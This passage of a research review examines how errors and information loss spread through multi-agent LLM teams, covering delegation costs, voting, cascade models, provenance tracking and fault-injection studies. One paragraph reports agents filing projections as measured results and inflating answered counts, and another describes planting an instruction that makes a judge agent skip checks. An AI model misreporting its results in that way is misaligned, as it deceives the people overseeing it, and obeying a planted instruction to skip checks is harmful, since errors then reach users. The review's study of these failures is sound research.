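Cost better explains how rare delegation is. A lone agent rereads its growing context each round, so its total input grows faster than the number of rounds, roughly as that number to the power 1.39. A two-layer team can therefore gather more findings for the same spending, and Rong He calculates that it delivers more than a lone agent once the task has over about 400 findings. The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. By this model, delegation was worthwhile in 0.7% to 11.3% of sessions, depending on the estimates used. The actual share is within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only a weak test of the model.

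### Whether managers really lose this much

The 57.1% figure comes from a single agent reading search results, and a manager reading its workers' reports would probably keep more. Search results are often irrelevant, so an agent may be right to ignore some of them. A worker has already selected what to include in its report and has written it to answer the manager's question. Rong He acknowledges that the measurement shows what agents carried forward, not what they could have carried forward.

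The formula also fits the data imperfectly. The agent carried forward roughly a third of the results whenever a search returned between 5 and about 41. If managers did the same with reports, each extra layer would cut the yield by about two thirds, a larger loss than the formula predicts.

How much information is lost depends heavily on what each agent has to do with it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed twelve-fact briefs through chains of six agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on the whole brief. A strong model retained at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, and all of them when told to write plain prose that conveyed every fact exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters retained 61% to 82%. At the strong model's rate, extra layers would lose almost nothing. But these agents had room to repeat everything, while a manager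 has to choose what to leave out. The test therefore shows that the losses in Rong He's data come mainly from selection, not from an inability to copy.

Selection can improve the final answer. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small models summarize long documents for a larger model that answered questions about them. On medical records, answers based on summaries by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers when it read the records itself. When a summary caused a failure, it omitted necessary details in 30.4% of cases and contained a wrong answer or no answer in the rest. A better summarizer also helped much more than a better model to read the summaries, so a developer with one strong model may do better to put it at the bottom of the tree than at the top.

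*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested four models from 2025 on facts such as the publication years of five books. Each model worked either alone with a search tool or as an orchestrator that could only send questions to workers running the same model. On facts the models could have learned in training, both arrangements scored 77%. On newer facts, the lone agent scored 75% and the team 66%, so the team gave 12% fewer correct answers. This is far less than the 46% loss in the yield formula, but a worker that returns one year has very little to summarize.

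Many of the team's mistakes began in the orchestrator's instructions to its worker. When asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, an orchestrator running GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of the song with that title, and the worker correctly answered 2015. Orchestrators added details like this more often than lone agents did in their own searches, and for new books the details were usually wrong. Failures also went unreported, so the orchestrator often had no way of knowing that anything had gone wrong. When a website refused access, lone agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for the teams.

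Orchestrators can also leave details out of a brief. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) traced failures in 292 pieces of software that AI teams had built. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator had a necessary detail, such as the name of a data field, but never passed it to the worker that wrote the code. The true share is probably higher, because the count excludes details that arrived after the worker had written the code.

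Information is also lost when agents summarize summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents play 56 small games whose rules they had to work out. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. By the end, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four rounds. The length limit was not the main cause, since 300 characters were enough to state all the rules of any game.

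Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of every earlier round, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of the rules, up from 24%. Giving each new agent the complete record eliminated the loss, so changing agents was not itself harmful. Liu's agents worked in sequence rather than in a tree, but access to full records should also help a team with managers. If the workers save their full reports where the orchestrator can open them, it can still find what a manager leaves out, and the yield formula no longer fully applies.

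### Votes lose views and summaries lose facts

A vote keeps only the winning answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They ended up split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the outvoted model was right in 25.5% of those cases. A judge that could always tell when the outvoted model was right could therefore have raised the team's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

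A manager that reads the arguments can recover some of these answers, because a good argument from one worker can outweigh a bad one from two. In *PoTRE* (2026), an agent that read all the workers' reasoning chose the correct answer in 22% to 41% of the cases where a vote would have rejected it, depending on the model. But such a manager can also overrule a majority that was right. The AI judge in *Minority Sentinel* read the debates and did more harm than good overall.

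*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how much this can reduce accuracy. On school mathematics problems, a model that solved each problem afresh after seeing the workers' answers was right in 35% of the cases where only a minority of workers had been right. It was right in 77% of the cases where the majority had been right, all of which a vote would have got right. At those rates, it beats a vote only if correct minorities are more than about two thirds as common as correct majorities, which is unlikely in a competent team. A method that examined the points where the workers' reasoning diverged was right in 65% of the minority cases and 97% of the majority cases.

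*Minority Sentinel* presents a more cautious option, a small statistical program that analyzes how the debate went, including whether the minority introduced new arguments and who changed sides. When it overturned a vote, it was right 81% of the time. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers set the program's threshold for intervening separately for each test, using that test's results.

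Summaries can lose minority views as well as facts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries consistently gave too little space to minority positions. Similarly, a manager whose workers disagree about a tax rate may report 20% and leave out the one worker who found that the rate had changed last month. If the manager reports how many workers gave each answer and attaches the dissenting worker's source, the orchestrator can check that source before deciding.

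## How one error spreads through a team

A worker reads an outdated page and reports that the tax rate on company cars is 20%, when it is now 25%. A second agent applies that rate to a fleet with a taxable value of $1 million and gets $200,000 instead of $250,000. A third writes a report that recommends a larger fleet because the tax is low, without giving the rate. A fourth checks the report against the calculation, finds that they agree and approves it. All four agents have relied on the wrong rate, although only the first read the page.

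This is an error cascade, in which members adopt a mistake from one another instead of each getting it from a common source. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. The third agent meets this definition because its bad recommendation relied on the 20% rate, even though it never repeated the figure. Searching the team's messages for "20%" would therefore miss that agent. The search would also flag any agent that caught the mistake and wrote "one worker reported 20%, but the tax authority gives 25%".

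A team reaches a false consensus when the average chance that its members hold a false claim rises above a set level and stays there for several rounds. A brief rise isn't enough, because the agents may still correct themselves.

### The spread model

REPA predicts how strongly a whole team will respond to an error, while Xie and colleagues' model follows one false claim from agent to agent. In each round, an agent adopts the claim with probability *β* from each neighbour that holds it. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*, whether by checking it, correcting itself or forgetting it. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

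*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Π(1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term is the chance that the agent held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and then adopted it. The symbol Π means multiplying over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, which gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on.

Suppose five agents all read one another's messages, *β* is 30%, *δ* is 10%, and one agent starts with the error. After one round, that agent still holds it with probability 90% and each of the others holds it with probability 30%, so the average is 42%. The average rises to 64% after two rounds and 78% after three, and levels off at about 88%. An agent that holds the error has a 10% chance of dropping it in each round, but one that does will probably soon pick it up again from the others.

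### When an error starts to grow

Early on, every *s*ᵢ is small. An agent is then unlikely to get the claim from two neighbours at once, and 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1, so the equation simplifies to

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + *β* × Σ*s*ⱼ(*t*)

where Σ adds up the same neighbours. For some patterns of *s* across the team, the sum over an agent's neighbours is the same multiple, *λ*, of the agent's own value for every agent. Each round then multiplies the whole pattern by 1 − *δ* + *βλ*. The largest possible *λ* is the network's largest eigenvalue, and it sets the pace of early growth. An error therefore grows at first if

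*βλ* > *δ*

When all nine members of a team read one another's messages, each has eight neighbours, so *λ* is 8. In a team with a hub and eight workers that talk only to the hub, an error at the hub can reach eight workers in one round and come back from all eight in the next. That is a factor of eight over two rounds, so *λ* is √8, or about 2.83. In a one-way chain, an error can never return to an agent that has passed it on, so *λ* is 0.

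| Team of nine | Largest eigenvalue | Adoption rate above which an error grows, if *δ* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 8 | 1.25% |
| Hub and eight workers, two-way | 2.83 | 3.5% |
| One-way chain | 0 | none |

This condition shows whether an error multiplies by circulating, but the wrong tax rate reached the report without circulating. By this test, an error in a chain never grows, yet it can still reach every agent. Xie and colleagues estimated that in one real chain, each agent adopts the error from the one before it with probability 98.5%. At that rate, a mistake by the first of nine agents reaches the last about 89% of the time.

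*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that the advantage the eigenvalues seem to give teams with few links depends on how much each agent communicates. If every agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, each new link weakens the others, and the early-growth condition no longer depends on topology. In a group chat, every message goes to everyone, so extra members don't weaken the existing links and the eigenvalue still matters.

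Links also help agents to correct one another. Niu and colleagues calculate that, in a team of 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent must hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With their example rates, if a third of the agents that hear an error adopt it, errors die out as long as each agent has at most 24 neighbours. Having 16 to 24 neighbours per agent therefore meets both requirements. If two thirds adopt the error, no number of neighbours meets both. The accuracy calculation assumes that agents make errors independently, so the case for extra links is weaker when agents share sources.

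### How far errors spread in real teams

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for building agent teams, two for each of three layouts. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source in the starting agent's instructions and tracked how many of the team's three or four agents came to rely on it. In five frameworks, every agent relied on it in every run. In the sixth, a LangChain chain, an average of 89% did. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the hub teams, it spread to the workers as soon as the hub adopted it, and in the teams where every agent read everything, it had spread by the third message. A reviewer agent did not reliably stop it.

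This was a severe test, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. A plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message rarely affected the final result in most frameworks, although in the worst case it did so in 47% of runs.

The table gives the rates that best fit a separate set of runs, in which teams of four received a false claim worded to sound authoritative. The rates for ordinary mistakes are probably lower. Xie and colleagues don't say which language model the agents used, so it is hard to apply these rates to other teams.

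| Framework | Layout | Adoption rate *β* | Recovery rate *δ* | Runs with the error in the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | centralized (hub) | 0.470 | 0.000 | 99.7% |
| CrewAI | centralized (hub) | 0.220 | 0.020 | 42.2% |
| LangChain | layered (chain) | 0.985 | 0.002 | 96.1% |
| MetaGPT | layered (chain) | 0.593 | 0.000 | 94.4% |
| AutoGen | decentralized (all to all) | 0.363 | 0.002 | 98.6% |
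| CAMEL | decentralized (all to all) | 0.270 | 0.010 | 99.7% |

The recovery rates are close to zero, so agents that adopted the claim almost never dropped it. LangGraph and CrewAI have the same layout but very different results, which suggests that how a framework routes and combines messages can matter more than its layout. The early-growth condition doesn't distinguish them, because both meet it. For a hub with three workers the eigenvalue is 1.73, and multiplying it by even CrewAI's adoption rate gives 0.38, far above its recovery rate of 0.02. Meeting the condition means only that an error will start to grow, and it may still not reach the final result within the few rounds a team has.

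The model fits these runs only roughly, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points. It was usually within a few points in a simpler experiment with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each layout. But that experiment used a meaningless random code and counted an agent as affected as soon as the code appeared in its output, so it measured whether agents repeated the code, not whether they relied on it.

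### Errors that start at the hub or the edge

In a centralized team, an error spreads much further when it starts in the supervisor than when it starts in a worker. In LangGraph, an error planted in the supervisor spread to 100% of the team, compared with 9.7% for one planted in a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

In a team of four, the spread model predicts that an error starting at the hub has an early advantage of only about 1.7 to 1 over one starting at a worker, but the measured ratios are 10 to 1 and 6 to 1. One reason may be that the model gives every link the same adoption rate, while workers probably accept a supervisor's instructions more readily than a supervisor accepts a worker's report. Some planted errors may also never have left the worker. One faulty agent in a team of four would account for 25%, so figures of 10% and 16% suggest that the supervisor sometimes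 didn't call on that worker.

A hub can therefore contain its workers' errors if it doesn't adopt them, but there is no agent above it to contain its own errors. A developer who can't check everything should first check what the orchestrator sends out, including its initial instructions.

Early checks also save work. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a task, the team had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. These figures measure how much work the team would have to redo, not whether the agents had become harder to correct.

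### Chains that reduce errors

Other chains of agents have removed more errors than they added. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had three models write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, in 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the third. Of the claims the researchers tracked between answers, agents corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% as errors and made 7% worse. Most of the rest did not appear in the next answer.

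Part of the improvement comes from the order of the models. Each model's average score exactly matches that of one position, so in the main experiment GPT-5.3, which scored worst, must always have gone first, and LLaMA-3-70B, which scored best, must always have gone third. Separate chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had a final score of about 0.33, still better than the 0.42 it scored when it went first, so a little over half of the improvement seems to come from revising earlier answers. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% along the longer chains, partly because agents also removed or distorted correct claims.

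The two sets of results are compatible, because agents can correct only what they know or can check. Jamshidi and colleagues' models had learned about photosynthesis in training, but Xie and colleagues' agents had not learned whether a project's data source had moved. The outdated tax rate may be worse than either, since a model trained before the change would have learned the old rate of 20% and would accept the error as correct.

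### False alarms in fish and sheep

Fish schools face the same problem when one member flees from a harmless shadow and others react to its movement. *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups* notes that in fish schools and starling flocks, information about a threat can pass through hundreds or thousands of animals with little loss. Yet according to *The case against efficiency*, false alarms in fish rarely spread beyond a few individuals, while true alarms can spread through whole schools.

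A response threshold could explain this difference. Suppose a fish watches eight neighbours, and each independently has a 5% chance of startling by mistake in a given minute. If the fish flees whenever at least one neighbour does, it will join a false alarm in 34% of those minutes. If it waits until two have fled, the figure drops to 6%. When a real predator appears and each neighbour has a 60% chance of noticing it, at least two will flee 99% of the time. A fish that waits for a second neighbour therefore avoids most false alarms and misses very few real ones.

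Real schools contain both quick and slow fish. In the experiments in *Schooling Fish Under Attack Are Not All Equal*, the same fish tended to startle early or late each time. The first to react took about 82 milliseconds, while the others took 255 on average. Slow fish may stop a false alarm that quick ones have started, but they can also block a true one. Unresponsive members can interrupt the spread of information about a predator, according to *Parasite infection disrupts escape behaviours in fish shoals*. Stronger evidence of danger can overcome some of this reluctance. *Collective escape waves provide a generic defence against different avian predators* found that fish hunted by birds produced more escape waves after an attack than before it, and more in response to larger birds.

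An experiment with sheep shows how animals that stay put can hold others back. In *Imitation Combined with A Characteristic Stimulus Duration Results in Robust Collective Decision-making*, Toulet, Gautrais and colleagues (2015) trained sheep to walk to a panel for food when a collar vibrated, then placed one trained sheep in groups with 7, 15 or 31 untrained ones. With 7 or 15, all the untrained sheep followed in every trial. With 31, either all of them followed or none did. A sheep was more likely to set off when more of the others were moving, and less likely when more were standing still. In a large group, the trained sheep could therefore reach the panel and stop before any others had followed.

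In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent that gets a claim from one neighbour is equally likely to adopt it whether seven others reject it or say nothing about it. If real agents behave this way, adding well-informed members to a team won't protect the others from a single confident mistake.

### Whether AI agents have thresholds

AI agents can apply a threshold when they have clear information about reliability. Niu and colleagues asked six copies of the model grok-4.3 a series of fictional questions with two possible answers. Each agent had its own source, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and the researchers made one agent send a false answer with a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, agents adopted the false answer if their own source was rated below 0.80, said they were unsure if it was rated exactly 0.80, and kept their own answer if it was rated higher.

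On average, the false answer convinced 0.67 neighbours when the first agent had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which was a third of those who heard it in each case. When the researchers let the error keep spreading, it convinced 20% of the other agents in the team with two neighbours each, and 33% in both of the more connected teams. Once every agent with a weak source had heard the error, extra links didn't spread it further, because the remaining agents rejected it.

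But the researchers supplied the ratings, so the experiment mainly shows that the model can compare two numbers. A worker on a real team seldom gets a message marked "80% reliable", and may give too much weight to a confident tone. In Xie and colleagues' tests, unsupported false claims usually failed to spread when worded plainly but usually spread when worded authoritatively. This suggests that agents have some resistance to errors, but that it depends too much on wording and too little on independent support.

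A developer could set a threshold explicitly by telling agents not to reuse a claim until two others have confirmed it, which is a simple form of quorum. By the same arithmetic as for the fish, this would stop most errors that agents make independently from spreading. It would not stop errors that agents share because they read the same outdated page.

### Tracing claims to their source

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this problem false corroboration. It proposes tracing each claim back through every summary and copy to the original sources. Two claims count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable original source and they have none in common. If two newspapers took the 20% rate from the same outdated page, and a worker read that page directly, their three reports count as one.

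Scholars of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad, have long judged reports by the chains of people who passed them on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. If each chain is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent chains are all wrong is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 20%, this chance is 4% for two chains and 0.8% for three.

Keeping a record of sources can also stop claims from changing as they move between agents. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) used chains of five small models to pass along claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received any new evidence. In one condition, the agents passed on plain text. In the other, they also passed on each claim's source, evidence,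 history and status as supported or unsupported.

| After five agents | Plain text | With a record of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original claim, one model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same meaning as the original claim, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported additions as a share of the text, one model throughout | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported additions as a share of the text, five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% |

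Some of this improvement may come from the format. The agents with records had to enter the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it instead of rewriting it. The records also didn't stop unsupported claims, which were more likely to reach the end of the chain intact. The label helps only if a later agent or a person acts on it, and it can get lost. In the mixed chain, the fourth model, Mistral 7B, passed on the complete record only 65% of the time.

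Records let people find errors afterwards. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a project in which agents filed projections as measured results and counted a model's hedged replies as answered questions. An audit caught the inflated numbers because the project had recorded where each experiment's results came from.

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software to block errors during a task. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the confirmed ones support and sends contradictory ones back for correction. The least strict setting forwards all other claims, labelled as uncertain. The middle setting checks only the uncertain claims from influential agents, such as hubs, against outside evidence, and the strictest setting checks all uncertain claims this way.

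| Method | Runs in which the error stayed out of the final result | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 13,212 | 101 |
| Software layer, cheapest setting | 89% | 20,789 | 150 |
| Software layer, hubs checked | 93% | 30,947 | 179 |
| Software layer, everything checked | 94% | 56,314 | 215 |

Blocking rejected claims was essential. When the researchers kept the strictest checks but let those claims through, the success rate fell to 3%, about the same as with no protection. When they blocked whole messages instead of single claims, the rate was 40%.

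In LangGraph, the least resource-intensive setting cut the estimated adoption rate from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the error fell from 80% to 18%. The estimated recovery rate was zero, so the error could still grow under the early-growth condition, but it spread too slowly to reach most agents before the task ended. A longer task might therefore need stricter checks.

The setting that uses the fewest tokens would probably not have caught the wrong tax rate, because nothing the team had confirmed contradicted it. It would have labeled the rate and passed it on, and the second agent could still have used it. Checking the rate against the tax authority's page would have caught the error but would have used more tokens. None of these experiments tested a rule that requires two independent sources, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that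 tests the whole path from a source to a final answer. Until such a benchmark exists, developers can reasonably start by checking what hubs send out. In Xie and colleagues' tests, this stopped almost as many errors as checking everything and used little more than half the tokens.

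## Whether an orchestrator that checks work contains errors

An orchestrator can check its workers' output and correct a mistake, such as an outdated tax rate, before any other agent uses it. This common argument for hierarchy in AI teams assumes that workers' errors pass through the orchestrator before they reach the result, that the orchestrator can detect them, and that it seldom adds errors of its own. Studies of animal groups provide little evidence on this, because baboons and guineafowl do not review one another's decisions before those decisions take effect.

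Suppose a team's workers get 20 tasks out of 100 wrong. The orchestrator corrects 15 of these errors and misses 5. It also spoils a tenth of the other 95 answers, perhaps by misreading a report or overruling a worker that was right. The team then gets 14.5 tasks wrong on average, which is still better than 20. In general, if workers are wrong with probability *e*, and the orchestrator corrects a fraction *d* of their errors but spoils a fraction *a* of the answers that would otherwise be right, checking helps only if

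*a* < *ed* / (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))

In this example, the orchestrator can spoil up to 15.8% of those answers before it adds more errors than it corrects. This limit falls as workers improve, so an orchestrator has to be more reliable to be worth having. If the workers get only 4 tasks in 100 wrong, the limit is 3.0%, and the same orchestrator would raise the team's error rate from 4% to almost 11%.

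### Results from 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues compared centralized teams with other arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, released in December 2025 and later expanded. The expanded version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and either a single agent or one of the four kinds of team. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

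Most teams had three workers. In a centralized team, the orchestrator could direct them for up to five rounds, while the agents in a decentralized team debated for three. Single agents received extra rounds to make up for working alone, and the reasoning budget averaged 4,800 tokens per task in every arrangement. But the budgets may not have matched completely, because single agents had almost the same average success rate as centralized teams and about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens, so the comparison may have favoured them.

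The table shows how much each kind of team changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
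| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, centralized teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent and independent teams did 1.7% better. The results for software repairs and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Centralized teams did best on financial analysis, but checking can explain only a small part of their gain. They raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent teams, which had no orchestrator to check their work, raised it to about 55%. About 20 of the 28 points therefore probably came from having several agents search at once. When a team researched a merger, for example, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. A single agent had to search these one after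 another and covered less.

The planning tasks took place in the video game Minecraft, where an agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used tokens that a single agent could have spent on planning. The workers had made no mistakes for the orchestrator to catch, and the orchestrator had caused the problem by dividing a task that didn't need dividing.

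Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that teams gain little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, since better workers leave fewer errors to correct. But decentralized teams still improved slightly on office tasks, even though a single agent already succeeded on 62.9% of them, and centralized teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though it succeeded on only 34.4%.

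### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that a team without an orchestrator fails 17 times as many tasks as a single agent on these benchmarks. If a single agent fails half of its tasks, a team can fail at most twice as many.

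The figures are trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Task-level amplification is a simpler measure: the team's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, but the values calculated from their average success rates are slightly lower.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Hybrid | Centralized |
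|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Failed tasks relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

These averages seem to cover only four of the benchmarks. With all six weighted equally, centralized teams succeeded on about 44.0% of tasks and single agents on 45.5%. Teams with an orchestrator therefore did better than teams with no way of combining their answers, but no better on average than an agent working alone.

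The trace-level figures are also hard to interpret. They are meant to reflect coordination failures, yet Kim and colleagues recorded no such failures in independent teams, which have the highest figure. The researchers also gave each kind of team a single figure for all benchmarks, so the figures can't show on which benchmarks checking works best. In their statistical model, error amplification did not predict success on its own (*p* = 0.66), although it was associated with worse results where single agents already did well.

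Independent teams are also a weak baseline for judging an orchestrator, because their collector doesn't take a vote, so any worker's mistake can go straight into the result. Kim and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't test whether an orchestrator would beat a simple majority vote.

Their breakdown of errors is better evidence that orchestrators can detect mistakes. The table shows how often each kind of error occurred.

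| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Centralized teams made the fewest of these errors, but teams of equals that checked one another's work did almost as well. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator too, but their rate of numerical errors was 26.4%, higher than a single agent's. They also had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having another agent check the work, whether or not that agent is in charge.

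Newer models may benefit more from an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on web research, and the centralized team beat the single agent with each: 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 44% to 36% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. With the two Gemini models, even independent teams did better than a single agent.

### When a worker is faulty

The errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments arose naturally, which makes it hard to tell where they started. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately made one agent in each team unreliable. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made mistakes the others were unlikely to notice, or altered its messages directly, normally by putting errors into a fifth of the lines.

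They tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures, on programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging chatbots' answers. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. The three structures ranked in the same order with both models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and both ways of introducing errors.

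In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a worker. In one it was a debater whose arguments went to a judge, and in the other it was a problem-solver whose work went to a critic. The judge and the critic always worked properly, so the experiment shows how well a sound supervisor copes with a bad worker, but not what happens when the supervisor is faulty.

Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did well because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer from agents doing the same work. A linear team had only one agent writing the code, so the tester that followed had no second version to compare it with. The hierarchical teams therefore had both a supervisor and extra workers, and a vote among those workers might have done just as well.

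The size of the gap is also uncertain for other reasons. One of the flat systems had only two agents, so a single faulty agent made up half the team. Two of the systems, one linear and one flat, ran only programming tasks, where faulty agents did the most damage. Scores fell by 22.6 points in programming and 4.7 in translation. Depending on how the researchers averaged the results, this could make linear and flat teams look worse than they are. Planted errors sometimes helped. One debate system got up to 12.1% better at judging answers, possibly because an obvious mistake made the other agents examine the question more carefully.

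### When a report gets lost

A worker can also do its job correctly and have its report lost or damaged on the way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web browsing, office work and software repairs. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, out of date, altered or incomplete. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the affected runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

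Zhou and colleagues use the same words as Huang and colleagues for different teams, so their seemingly opposite results may not conflict. Zhou and colleagues' sequential team is a chain of a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision. Their flat team adds a link that sends the worker's evidence straight to the final agent. Their hierarchical team has a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor has no other report to use instead.

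The extra link helped only when it carried information that the main route had lost. When the worker's report was lost on its way to the verifier or supervisor, the flat team's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other teams'. When the fault affected the worker's instructions or the results from its tools, the same damage reached the final agent by both routes, and the difference was less than one percentage point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also attributes the flat teams' advantage to this extra link.

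In 97% of such cases, though, a user would probably not see a wrong answer. Some tasks counted as successful only if the agents had received the right evidence as well as the right answer. One run counted as a failure because three fields of supporting evidence had gone missing, even though the final answer was correct.

Detection is difficult because a faulty message can still look valid, as in that run, where the verifier accepted it. Among the failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, while every failure in which the worker's report never arrived gave some sign. For example, if a message about a tax rate loses the words "until March", an orchestrator may not notice that anything is missing.

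Changing the model helped little, because even a better model can't recover a report that it never receives. On the same 1,408 cases, switching to another model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat team fixed 19.3% to 27.0%.

### When the plan or the checker is faulty

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, two of which show what a checker can add. MetaGPT passes work along a line of specialists, while Table-Critic has a judge that sends wrong answers back for correction. The table gives the share of each system's normally solved tasks that it still solved with the fault. The ranges cover two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

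| Fault | MetaGPT (line of specialists) | Table-Critic (with a judge) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| An agent with a confused role | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| Agents told to trust others' work without checking | 0% | 6–71% |

Table-Critic coped much better than MetaGPT with a bad plan or a confused agent, which a working judge can correct. It did much worse when the user's instructions were faulty, probably because the judge was working from the same instructions and so wasn't an independent check. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables.

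The last row shows a test in which Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answers it received, then put mistakes into those answers. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6.3% of the tasks it normally could, because the judge followed the instruction and let the mistakes through. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 70.6%, because that model often checked the answers despite the instruction. Someone could plant such an instruction deliberately, but a developer might also write one by accident, for example by telling an orchestrator that a specialist's reports are always reliable.

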